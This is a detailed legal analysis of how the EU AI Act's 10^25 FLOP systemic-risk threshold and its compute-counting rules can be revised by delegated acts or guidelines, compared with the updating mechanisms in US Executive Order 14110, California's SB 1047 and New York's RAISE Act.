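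The wording of Article 51(3) is an argument against reading it as a power to change how training compute is counted. It lets the Commission amend "thresholds", and training compute is the quantity being measured, not a threshold. Article 290 requires the law to define the scope of a delegated power explicitly, so it is hard to infer a power that the legislature left out. Recital 111 also counts compute only up to deployment. The recital is not binding, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and a delegated act under Article 51(3) could not rewrite it.

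In 2018, the EU's General Court annulled a delegated act because of the measurement method it prescribed. An EU directive on energy labels required information about the energy that products consume during use, but the Commission's delegated act for vacuum cleaners prescribed tests with an empty dust container. The manufacturer Dyson challenged the act, and the court held that testing an empty machine disregarded an essential element of the directive. The word "training" in Article 51(2) could well limit what the Commission can choose to count, just as "during use" limited its choice of test for vacuum cleaners.

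Counting inference would also change which kinds of model the rule covers, because a modest model could enter the class by attracting enough customers. The legislature treated reach as relevant to systemic risk, but it put the number of users in a separate list of criteria, which the Commission considers when it designates a model individually. Making the compute count depend on popularity would change that arrangement, and looks more like a political choice than a technical update.

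The case against seems stronger for inference after release than for computing during training, such as generating rollouts or running a reward model. For computing during training, the Commission could claim to be clarifying what "training" already covers. Article 53(5), a separate power over measurement and calculation methods, may offer a better legal basis for that clarification.

The Commission could deal with inference more safely by using its power over indicators. It could list a set of difficult tests and require providers to run them with a stated amount of computing per question. A model that became highly capable by reasoning for a long time would score highly, and the provider would not have to count any of that computing as training. The act would stay closer to the wording of Article 51, which already provides for evaluating capabilities with benchmarks and indicators.

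Lowering the threshold to account for inference would work badly. To cover a model that makes up for less training with more inference, the Commission would have to cut the threshold steeply (to below 10^24 in Ansari's illustration), and the presumption would then also apply to many weaker models that use very little inference.

Providers could challenge any of these choices in court. Dyson challenged the vacuum-cleaner rules directly, and a provider that the Commission fined under a new threshold could argue in its defense that the delegated act was invalid. An ambitious act therefore carries a risk, because the Commission might apply it for years before a court annulled it.

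### The criteria for designating individual models

The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class by decision, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, even if the model's training compute is below the threshold. According to Out-Law, these criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute and the number of registered end users. The annex also covers benchmarks, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

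Article 52(4) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts that specify and update these criteria, under the same Article 97 procedure. The Commission has more freedom over content here, because the annex already covers much more than training compute. For example, the Commission could probably specify that the assessment of a model's capabilities should consider how much those capabilities improve with more inference. It is somewhat unclear whether "updating" the criteria includes adding one unrelated to any on the present list.

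Changing Annex XIII would have a less immediate effect than changing the threshold. Once a model's training compute passes the threshold, the presumption applies automatically and the provider has to notify the Commission. A new criterion in the annex affects a model only once the Commission has examined that model and decided to designate it.

The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry to revise the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, described an internal Commission document that set priorities for the year. The criteria were among the items that the Commission had "de-prioritized". LexisNexis, which summarized the report, said it was uncertain whether this ruled out adoption in 2026.

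### Where the threshold stood in 2026

The Commission has signaled several times that it might revise the compute threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that at an AI Board meeting on September 18, the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold. The headline of the LexisNexis summary lists a "compute-threshold review" among the Commission's priorities for 2026. A review may not lead to a change, however, and in April Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

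The legislature had an opportunity to change the threshold itself in the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed that law on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The final version appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and entered into force three days later, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

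The Omnibus left Article 51, Article 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. It amended Article 97 only to add two new delegated powers, one on overlaps with product-safety law and one on the bodies that assess high-risk systems. These new powers run for five years from July 2026. The powers over the threshold and the designation criteria keep their original term and objection period.

The Parliament and the Council kept the reference to Article 51(3) when they restated Article 97, which left the decision about the threshold with the Commission. This should not be read as an endorsement of 10^25. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules because it could revise the number by delegated act.

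The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. A delegated act adopted after that date could not take effect before late October unless both the Parliament and the Council waived the rest of the objection period. An act adopted between April and July could have taken effect sooner, but the Commission would have had to decide on the change, consult national experts and collect feedback within about three months. The threshold was therefore almost certainly still 10^25 in early October 2026.

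### The dispute over 10^26

The industry submission in the German lobby register urges the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2, 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It argues that the 10^25 threshold covers a broader range of less capable models than the legislature intended. The submission names no author, so readers cannot tell whose models a higher threshold would exempt.

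The claim about the legislature's intention has some support. Erben and colleagues recommended the same figure for a similar reason. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The definition in Article 3 suggests that the class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones. If so, a threshold that tens of models exceed is probably too low.

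Under the proposed threshold, Meta's Llama 3 405B would no longer raise the presumption. Its pre-training compute was nearly four times the present threshold but less than half of the proposed one, and few people would now call it one of the most advanced models. A higher threshold would not stay selective for long, however. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, they will grow tenfold in roughly 20 months, and the Commission would face the same question again.

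France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold, and Bertuzzi reports that they want to ease the regulatory burden on their own companies. That is a legitimate aim but a weak basis for a delegated act. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and it does not mention competitiveness. If the Commission gave relief for European firms as its main reason, a court might find that it had used the power for the wrong purpose. The Commission would need to base the change on technical evidence, such as the number and relative capability of the models above 10^25.

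The argument for a lower threshold is that training has become more efficient. Out-Law observes that a reduction would recognize the effect of DeepSeek's methods on other developers, though it does not recommend one. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about 3.6 × 10^24 operations in total to train R1, so the Commission would have to cut the threshold to about a third of its present level to bring that model under the presumption. The cut would also bring in older, much less capable models trained with the same compute. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would instead consider designating a mainstream model such as DeepSeek's individually.

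A more practical reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 is that a provider can try to rebut the presumption. If the threshold is somewhat too low, the provider of a harmless model has to notify the Commission and argue its case. If it is too high, the provider of a dangerous model has no duty to evaluate it, reduce its risks or report serious incidents until the Commission notices the model and designates it. Anyone who thinks the second mistake is much worse has reason to keep the current threshold. But the argument depends on the Commission having enough staff to deal with dozens of notifications and rebuttals.

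Bertuzzi reports that some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, support combining a revised threshold with a new rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows rebuttal, so this presumably means an easier or clearer route.

The submission itself gives a reason not to rely on a higher threshold alone, conceding that a compute threshold can overlook large performance gains that developers achieve with relatively little compute. It favors assessing capabilities directly. Raising the threshold tenfold would make the problem worse, because more of these efficient models would fall below it. The submission also warns that a company whose model is just under the threshold might avoid small safety modifications because the added compute would push the model over. That incentive exists at any fixed threshold, including 10^26.

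An EU threshold of 10^26 would match California's figure, which may appeal to companies that operate in both places. Those companies would still face two different tests, because the laws differ in what compute counts toward the threshold.

Article 51(3) would allow the Commission to raise the compute threshold and add capability indicators in the same delegated act. This would remove older, weaker models from the presumption while giving the Commission a way to identify efficient models that a higher threshold would miss. It would also take more work than changing one figure, because the Commission would have to choose the tests and defend the scores. If the Commission raises the threshold first and puts off adding indicators and updating the Annex XIII criteria, it will have to identify capable models below 10^26 one at a time, using the criteria from 2024.

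## Changing the EU counting method: delegated acts and guidelines

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to adopt binding methods for calculating training compute. This power is separate from its power to change the threshold that a provider compares its total with. The Commission has so far relied instead on its July 2025 guidelines, which it can change without the Parliament or the Council.

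### The powers in Article 53

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the computing used to train the model (point 2(d)) and the model's energy consumption (point 2(e)).

Under Article 53(5), the Commission may adopt delegated acts that "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" for the annex, particularly those two points. These acts are meant to make the documentation comparable and verifiable, according to *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They would go through the same Article 97 procedure as a new threshold. Article 53(5) never requires the Commission to adopt a method, whereas the Commission has a conditional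 duty to update the threshold.

The figures providers produce today are not very comparable, because the guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. Suppose two companies each use exactly 10^25 FLOP but can only estimate the amount. One could report 7.7 × 10^24 and the other 1.42 × 10^25, almost twice as much, and both would be within the margin.

The guidelines' two methods can also give different results for the same training run. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and calculate them again when they update the model. The guidelines exclude this recomputation from the count. But the chips still spend time on it, so the hardware formula includes it unless the provider adjusts the figure for average chip use to leave it out. Repeating a whole forward pass adds about 2P operations per token to the usual 6P, an increase of a third. A delegated act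 could specify which figure for chip use providers must apply.

Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI and also Annex XII, which lists the information providers must give to companies that build products on their models. The Commission could use this power to require providers to report training compute by stage, with separate figures for pre-training, generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model. A regulator could then see whether a provider had left out the rollouts, and could recalculate old totals if the scope of the count changed. The amendment would not by itself change which operations count towards the threshold.

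The Commission had probably used neither power by the end of July 2026. It had not prescribed a method in July 2025, since the guidelines let providers choose their own. The Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still referred providers to the guidelines in April 2026 and mentioned no binding method. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent changes dated July 30, 2026, doesn't mention one either. This evidence is indirect, and weaker for amendments to the annexes than for a calculation method.

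### Whether a documentation method would govern the presumption

If the Commission adopted a method under Article 53(5), every provider required to document its training compute would have to use it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the same method would also apply when determining if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations under Article 51(2).

On a narrow reading, a calculation method adopted under Article 53(5) would not apply to classification under Article 51. Article 53(5) exists "for the purpose of facilitating compliance with Annex XI", which is about documentation. Article 51 covers classification and gives the Commission a separate power that does not mention calculation methods. Since the scope of a delegated power has to be explicit, a court may hesitate to apply a method from one article to the other.

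The guidelines give some support to this reading because they already use two definitions of training compute. The narrower one covers only parameter updates, so a documentation method that followed it would leave out the compute used to generate rollouts and would be unsuitable for the presumption.

On a broad reading, the Act treats training compute as a single quantity, so a provider should not be able to give two figures for the same model. If the Article 53 method applied only to documentation, a provider could record 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in its technical file and then use another method to argue that the model was below the Article 51(2) threshold, which would defeat the aim of verifiable figures. Article 51(2) prescribes no method, so a court that needed one could reasonably look to Article 53.

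The narrow reading creates a practical problem for open-source models. Article 53(2) exempts their providers from the duty to keep this documentation unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. The provider of an open-source model close to 10^25 FLOP must therefore estimate its compute before it knows whether the duty applies. Under the narrow reading, the binding method would not govern this first and most important estimate.

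The narrow reading is still more likely, because the purpose stated in Article 53(5) limits the power. But the two readings might differ little in practice. The Commission could announce in its guidelines that it would use the same method to apply Article 51(2), and a provider whose own documentation showed a total above the threshold would struggle to defend a lower figure. Timing would still be a problem, because a provider may have to notify the Commission during training, when it has only a forecast of the total, and a method written for finished models might not cover how to make that forecast.

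### How the Commission can revise its guidelines

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases. A provider can therefore count compute differently and defend its method, but the Commission will probably start from its own method.

The Commission says that its list of excluded compute "may change as technology evolves". In the final section of the guidelines, it undertakes to review them as soon as it considers a review necessary, but it has set no date. The grounds for review include providers' experience, technological and market developments, enforcement, and rulings of the Court of Justice. After a review, the Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines.

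Enforcement cannot have contributed much to a review so far. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Technological change is a stronger reason for a review, because reinforcement learning has grown so much since early 2025.

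The AI Office can also explain its views less formally. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes a set of frequently asked questions that the office compiled from webinars and consultations, including some on how compute thresholds relate to the systemic-risk class. An FAQ answer may be the quickest way to clear up a point such as how to treat rollouts, but a provider could rely on it less than on the guidelines.

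### What changed between April and July 2025

The guidelines went through one substantial public revision before they were final. A consultation opened on April 22, 2025 with the AI Office's working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, and closed on May 22. The Commission showed a later version to the member states on June 30 and published the guidelines on July 18, 87 days after the consultation opened.

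The best-known change concerns which models count as general-purpose. The Act gives no compute figure for this level, which is lower than the systemic-risk threshold. A recital says only that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should be considered general enough. In April, the AI Office proposed presuming that a model qualified if it could generate text or images and its training compute exceeded 10^22 FLOP. In July, the Commission raised the figure to 10^23 and called it an "indicative criterion".

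In a footnote, the Commission explains that the April examples included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided these models were not representative of those the Act should cover.

The figure rose tenfold in three months because the Commission chose a different sample of models, without any sign that training practice had changed. The working paper used four models, ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 5 × 10^22. The guidelines drop the two smallest and use eight models, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23. The estimate for an image generator on both lists also changed, from 1.2 × 10^23 to about 10^23, because the Commission assumed that its chips ran at 50% of peak speed, while the AI Office had assumed 56%.

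The Commission also changed the rules for calculating compute:

| Point | April working paper | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Approximations presumed valid if they change the result by less than 5% | Overall error of up to 30% of the reported figure |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from human feedback named as part of training | Not named in the compute annex |
| Private synthetic data | Reasonable estimates allowed where precise information is impractical | Count all generated data, including discarded data |
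| Training a reward model | Not addressed | Excluded |
| P in the formula 6PD | Parameters active in each forward pass | All parameters, for some dense models only |
| Chips used with several number formats | Use a weighted average of peak speeds | No specific instruction |

The wider margin is meant to help, among others, providers who have to make the estimate before training ends. For a reported total of 10^25 FLOP, a 5% margin is 5 × 10^23 FLOP and a 30% margin is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

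Some of the other changes make the rules less helpful for reinforcement learning. The July text has a general rule broad enough to cover it, but no longer mentions it by name. It also drops the instruction on number formats, which would have helped developers who, like Nvidia, generate rollouts in one format and make the updates in another.

The July version of the 6PD formula is also easier to misapply. Qwen3.5-397B, the base model for Thomson, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. A provider that ignored the restriction to dense models and entered the full number would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23. Under the April wording, the same provider would have entered 17 billion.

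The July text gives clearer instructions on synthetic data. It also settles a question about reward models that the working paper had left open, but the exclusion it adopts was not in that paper, so consultation respondents had no chance to comment on it.

In its working paper, the AI Office wrote that pre-training still made up the vast majority of training compute for the most advanced models, and it planned to have providers estimate that part before they began. This assumption matters for any future revision, and it has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown.

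The 2025 consultation shows that the Commission can change a counting rule within three months, but conditions then favored a quick change. No provider had yet organized its records around the working paper, and the Commission wanted to finish before the duties began on August 2. A revision of guidelines already in use would have no such deadline and would affect providers who had relied on the old text.

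### No amended version in 2026

The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025 and lists no amendment. The Swedish version, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), showed the same date and files on August 25, 2026. Mayer Brown gives two other dates for the guidelines, April 28 and July 18, 2026, which might suggest a newer version, but neither page shows one.

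Both of Mayer Brown's dates therefore look like mistakes. The July date has the right day and month but the wrong year. The April date matches a 2026 copy of the Commission's overview page, whose wording the firm follows closely, so the firm may have mistaken the date of a web update for the date of the guidelines. The firm also describes the same 10^23 criterion that the Commission published in 2025.

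The July 2025 document is an annex to a communication in which the Commission approved the content of a draft, so a later formal adoption date would not mean that the counting rules had changed. As of late August 2026, the 2025 text was still in use.

### The vacuum-cleaner case

The vacuum-cleaner labels that Dyson challenged are the strongest warning about binding measurement methods. The EU's 2010 energy-labeling directive required the Commission to adopt delegated acts for each type of product, and expressly allowed it to specify "the measurement standards and methods to be used". The Commission adopted one for vacuum cleaners in May 2013. From September 2014, manufacturers had to label their machines using results from tests with an empty dust container.

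In October 2013, Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, asked the General Court to annul the act. According to *Dyson v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2018), the company argued that a machine can lose suction and use more energy as dust collects. It said that testing with an empty container would therefore mislead buyers and give manufacturers no reason to design machines that keep working well as they fill up. The directive, by contrast, concerned the energy products consume "during use".

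Dyson lost at first. In 2015 the General Court of the European Union found that the company had not shown that more reliable, accurate and reproducible tests existed, according to the court's press release, *Dyson’s action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015). The judges treated the case as a dispute about the Commission's technical judgment, so they would step in only if the Commission had made an obvious error.

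The Court of Justice set most of that ruling aside in May 2017. It held that Dyson's main complaint was that the Commission had exceeded its power. How much discretion a law gives the Commission is a different question from whether the Commission has stayed within that law's limits. According to Dyson's account of the appeal ruling, the Commission had to choose, where technically possible, a method that measured performance in "conditions as close as possible to actual conditions of use".

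The case then returned to the General Court, which annulled the act on November 8, 2018. In the ruling, as quoted by Courthouse News, the court found that the Commission had failed to meet the directive's first condition because it chose a method based on an empty container, and that this failure was enough to decide the case.

The court annulled the whole act, including the parts that Dyson did not object to. ProductIP's *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately*, a notice from a company that sells compliance software, explains that the test could not be separated from the rest of the act, so vacuum cleaners could have no energy label until the Commission adopted a new one. Manufacturers had used the labels for more than four years by the time of the annulment.

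A review clause did not save the method. In the 2013 act, the Commission had promised to review the method within five years and specifically to consider whether tests with a partly filled container were feasible, so it already knew about the weakness. The five-year deadline passed about three months before the court's ruling.

### What the ruling means for a compute method

A delegated act under Article 53(5) would have a similar structure. The legislature named a quantity, the compute used for training, and let the Commission work out how to measure it. Even an express power over methods, such as the one in the energy-labeling directive, would not let the Commission measure a different quantity.

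If the Commission prescribed the 6PD formula and limited D to pre-training tokens, the calculation would be simple and anyone could repeat it. But for the model close to the threshold in the earlier example, the formula would miss about a sixth of the total (1.8 × 10^24 of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP) if the updates and all the rollouts count. A court might accept that as an approximation. If developers used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the formula would miss half the total. It would then resemble the test with the empty container, because it would leave out conditions that are normal in practice.

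The analogy is imperfect because the requirement to stay close to actual use came from a directive meant to inform buyers about consumption "during use". Article 53(5) instead asks for comparable and verifiable documentation, which gives the Commission a better argument for a simple standard method. According to Dyson, the appeal ruling also allowed for technical limits. But the Commission could hardly argue that counting rollouts is impossible, because the Thomson developers counted them by tracking their own chips.

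Some of the exclusions in the guidelines might be harder to defend in a binding act. For example, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, but this compute arguably falls within Recital 111 because developers train reward models to improve other models. Excluding it may be sensible, as it is hard to attribute when several models share one reward model. In a delegated act, though, the Commission would need to show that the exclusion was a detail of measurement and did not alter what the legislature had decided to count.

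A compute method that was accurate when adopted could become inaccurate as developers change how they train, unlike the vacuum-cleaner test, which departed from ordinary use from the beginning. EU courts generally judge an act by the facts at the time of its adoption, so these later changes would probably not make the method invalid. A challenger would have to argue that the Commission had failed to update it, and Article 53(5) sets no deadline for updates.

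The affected companies may also have little reason to challenge an undercount, since a provider that stays below the threshold because the method ignores its rollouts benefits from the mistake. A challenge is more likely to come from a provider whose total the method overstates, a competitor that has to count more than its rival, or a member state, which can sue without showing that the act affects it directly.

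The ruling does not threaten the guidelines in the same way. Because they are not binding, a provider could not normally ask the court to annul them. It would instead wait for an enforcement decision and argue that the Commission had misread the Act. If it won, the Commission would have to change its approach, but the Act's threshold and duties would remain in force.

If the Commission adopts a binding method, it could limit the damage from a successful legal challenge by putting the method and any new threshold in separate acts. If one act contained both, a court that rejected the method could annul the new threshold too, just as the vacuum-cleaner labelling rules were annulled along with their test method.

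## Letting a US agency rewrite the definition by regulation

Two American texts from 2023 and 2024 each set an interim compute threshold and required an agency to replace it by regulation. The agency publishes a draft, takes written comments from the public, and issues a final rule, which binds companies without a vote in the legislature.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 let a federal agency rewrite the definition, and SB 1047 would have let a California agency do the same. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives an agency broad power to make rules but keeps the compute threshold in the statute.

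### The updating clause in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could perform well at tasks that threaten security, the economy or public health. Under section 4.2, companies developing them had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

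The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that determined which models and computing clusters the reporting duties covered, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis" (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

Until Commerce had defined its own conditions, the order applied the duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the interim figure was 10^23.

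"Technical conditions" is a broader term than the "thresholds" that the European Commission can amend under Article 51(3). Commerce could probably have changed which compute counted and how it was estimated, as well as the threshold itself. But the order gave no criteria for choosing a new threshold, no upper or lower limit, and no date for the first update.

The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Commerce was to decide which models those were and revise the decision "as necessary and appropriate". Until it did, the threshold was again 10^26 operations, together with a test for the size of the computing cluster.

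The interim number let the government start without a regulation. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency responsible for the reporting rules, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

### What the Commerce Department proposed in 2024

BIS published its draft regulation on September 11, 2024, more than ten months after the order, and gave the public until October 11 to comment. The draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense.

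The proposed rule kept the figure of 10^26. It did change other parts of the counting rule, as the operative text in the Federal Register (2024) shows:

- **Unit.** One multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report roughly half as much compute for the same training.
- **Scope.** "Training" means any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition names reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example.
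- **Trigger.** The order covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule covered a "training run" that uses more than 10^26.
- **Clusters.** The networking speed in the test for large clusters rises from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and the machines no longer need to be in one data center.

The new trigger might not have covered some models whose total compute was above the order's figure. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the order's figure, but if each stage is a separate training run, neither is above the figure in the rule. BIS could have answered that both stages belong to one process of learning. Its definition of training is broad enough to support that reading, but a final rule would have needed to state it.

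The definition also leaves open how to count rollouts that a developer discards. The model doesn't learn from them directly, though generating them is part of the process by which it learns.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, and that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. It expected the number of covered companies to grow, but wrote that later updates to the technical conditions might limit that growth, which suggests it expected to raise the threshold over time. BIS invited comments on the threshold but gave no schedule for reviewing it and no method for choosing a new one.

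### How the power ended

Commerce had not finalized the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's entry on the proposal (2024), and there is no sign that it did so later. Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Commerce was therefore unlikely to finish the rule on its own initiative.

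The duty to update the threshold had lasted less than 15 months, and Commerce never changed the number in that time.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 13603, from 2012, had also delegated to Commerce the power to collect information under that statute, so the department may therefore still be able to ask developers about their training runs. But the revocation removed the instruction to do so and the duty to keep the definition current.

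A final rule would probably have lasted somewhat longer than the order. Commerce would normally have needed another regulation to repeal it, and the draft listed the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order among its legal bases. But the promise to update the threshold appears only in the explanatory part of the draft, which attributes it to the 2023 order. The operative text includes the 10^26 figure but has no review clause. If Trump had revoked the order after Commerce finalized the rule, companies might have kept reporting under a threshold that no one had a duty to revise.

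A President can quickly create an updating power by executive order, without a vote in Congress, and the next President can end it just as quickly. A statute would have been harder to undo, although a new administration could still have changed the regulations made under it. Commerce's export rule of January 2025 had its own adjustable compute threshold and did not depend on the revoked order, but AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) now lists it as defunct.

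Ansari argues that Executive Order 14110 showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting, even though no one had tested the accuracy of the reports. The 2024 survey gives this some support, but it is weaker evidence about updating the definition, which Commerce had only begun to attempt.

### What SB 1047 would have let California's agency change

SB 1047 put the updating power in a statute and described it in much more detail. The bill would have required developers of the largest models ("covered models") to adopt safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and pay for independent audits. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has one definition of a covered model for the period before January 1, 2027, and another from that date.

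The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing when the training or fine-tuning began.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures. The bill required it to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after, so that the definition kept up with technology, scientific literature and accepted standards, and applied to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from weapons or cyberattacks. The bill used "shall", although the law firm blog Inside Global Tech describes this as something the agency "may" do.

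The agency also had to consider three things:

- how much compute developers had used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies

The first of these would have given the agency a one-sided view, because it refers only to models that are already covered. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have been part of that evidence, though the agency could still have learned about it from the scientific literature or from commenters.

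The agency's power was also limited to changing the two numbers. The bill didn't specify which operations count or how developers should estimate them, and it didn't authorize the agency to do so. A developer that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that it had neither trained a model above 10^26 nor fine-tuned one that was already covered. The agency could not have settled whether that argument was right by setting a new threshold.

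### The cost floor

The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million thresholds, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms. They would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, starting in 2026.

This would have limited the agency more than it might seem, since a model had to pass both tests. If T is the agency's compute threshold and p is the price of one operation, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its compute C satisfied

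C > max(T, $100 million ÷ p)

Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The table also shows double that price, because their estimate may be too low, and half that price, in case computing became cheaper. The figures ignore inflation.

| Agency's threshold | Price of 10^26 operations | Compute above which the bill covers a model |
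|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26 | $70 million | 3 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^25 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million, halving the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would not have changed which models the bill covered. The agency could raise the compute level at which the law applied, but could lower it only as far as the cost floor allowed. If the price of computing then fell by half, the bill would stop covering models trained with between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.9 × 10^26 operations, even if the agency did nothing.

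That protected smaller companies, which was a reasonable aim, but it left the agency little room to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. A developer that built a dangerous model for $60 million would have remained outside the law whatever threshold the agency chose.

### The board and the default rule

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulation before a new threshold could take effect. The Governor would have appointed five members, with state Senate confirmation: one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members.

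The bill barred board members from taking instructions from anyone or holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed them could have removed them at will. Assuming the board decided by simple majority, a Governor could probably have got a regulation approved or blocked by choosing and replacing five of its members.

If the agency missed the first deadline or the board refused its approval, the 2024 definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. The bill had no separate provision for later years, but nothing in it made an adopted threshold expire, so the most recent one would presumably have continued to apply. This avoided a gap in the law, and it also meant that companies happy with the existing number would lose nothing if the agency was late.

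### New York kept the number in the statute

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she signed those amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gave it rulemaking authority, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

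The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 figure as California's SB 53 and counts the same activities. The definition includes no interim date and mentions no agency.

The office may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. Power to implement a statute does not normally include power to change a number the legislature wrote into it, so the office probably can't replace 10^26 by regulation.

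Two other parts of the Act support this reading. Where lawmakers wanted the office to alter how a duty applies, they said so and set conditions, as they did in allowing it to let developers report safety incidents under an equivalent federal standard. And from January 1, 2028, the office must produce a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates to this article", though it would have little need to recommend a new threshold if it could adopt one itself.

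The office may have more freedom to regulate the other two parts of the counting rule. Like SB 53, the Act doesn't say which parts of reinforcement learning count. A regulation requiring developers to count discarded rollouts, or the computing used to run a judge model, would arguably implement the definition rather than change it. The office could perhaps prescribe an estimation method in the same way. A rule that counted computing only loosely connected to training would be easier to challenge.

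### How the three designs compare

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting four other officials | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, which receives recommendations from the office |
| How often | "As needed on a regular basis" | Every year, starting by January 1, 2027 | No schedule for changes, and a yearly report from 2028 |
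| Within what limits | Technical conditions for reporting, with no stated criteria | Two compute figures, with stated criteria and fixed cost floors | The office may implement the definition but probably not amend the number |
| If the agency does nothing | The interim 10^26 stays | The 2024 definition, or probably the latest regulation, stays | 10^26 stays |

SB 1047 set the firmest timetable, and the executive order gave the agency the most freedom over what to change. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act falls between the two, since it names the thresholds and gives a standard for changing them but sets no date.

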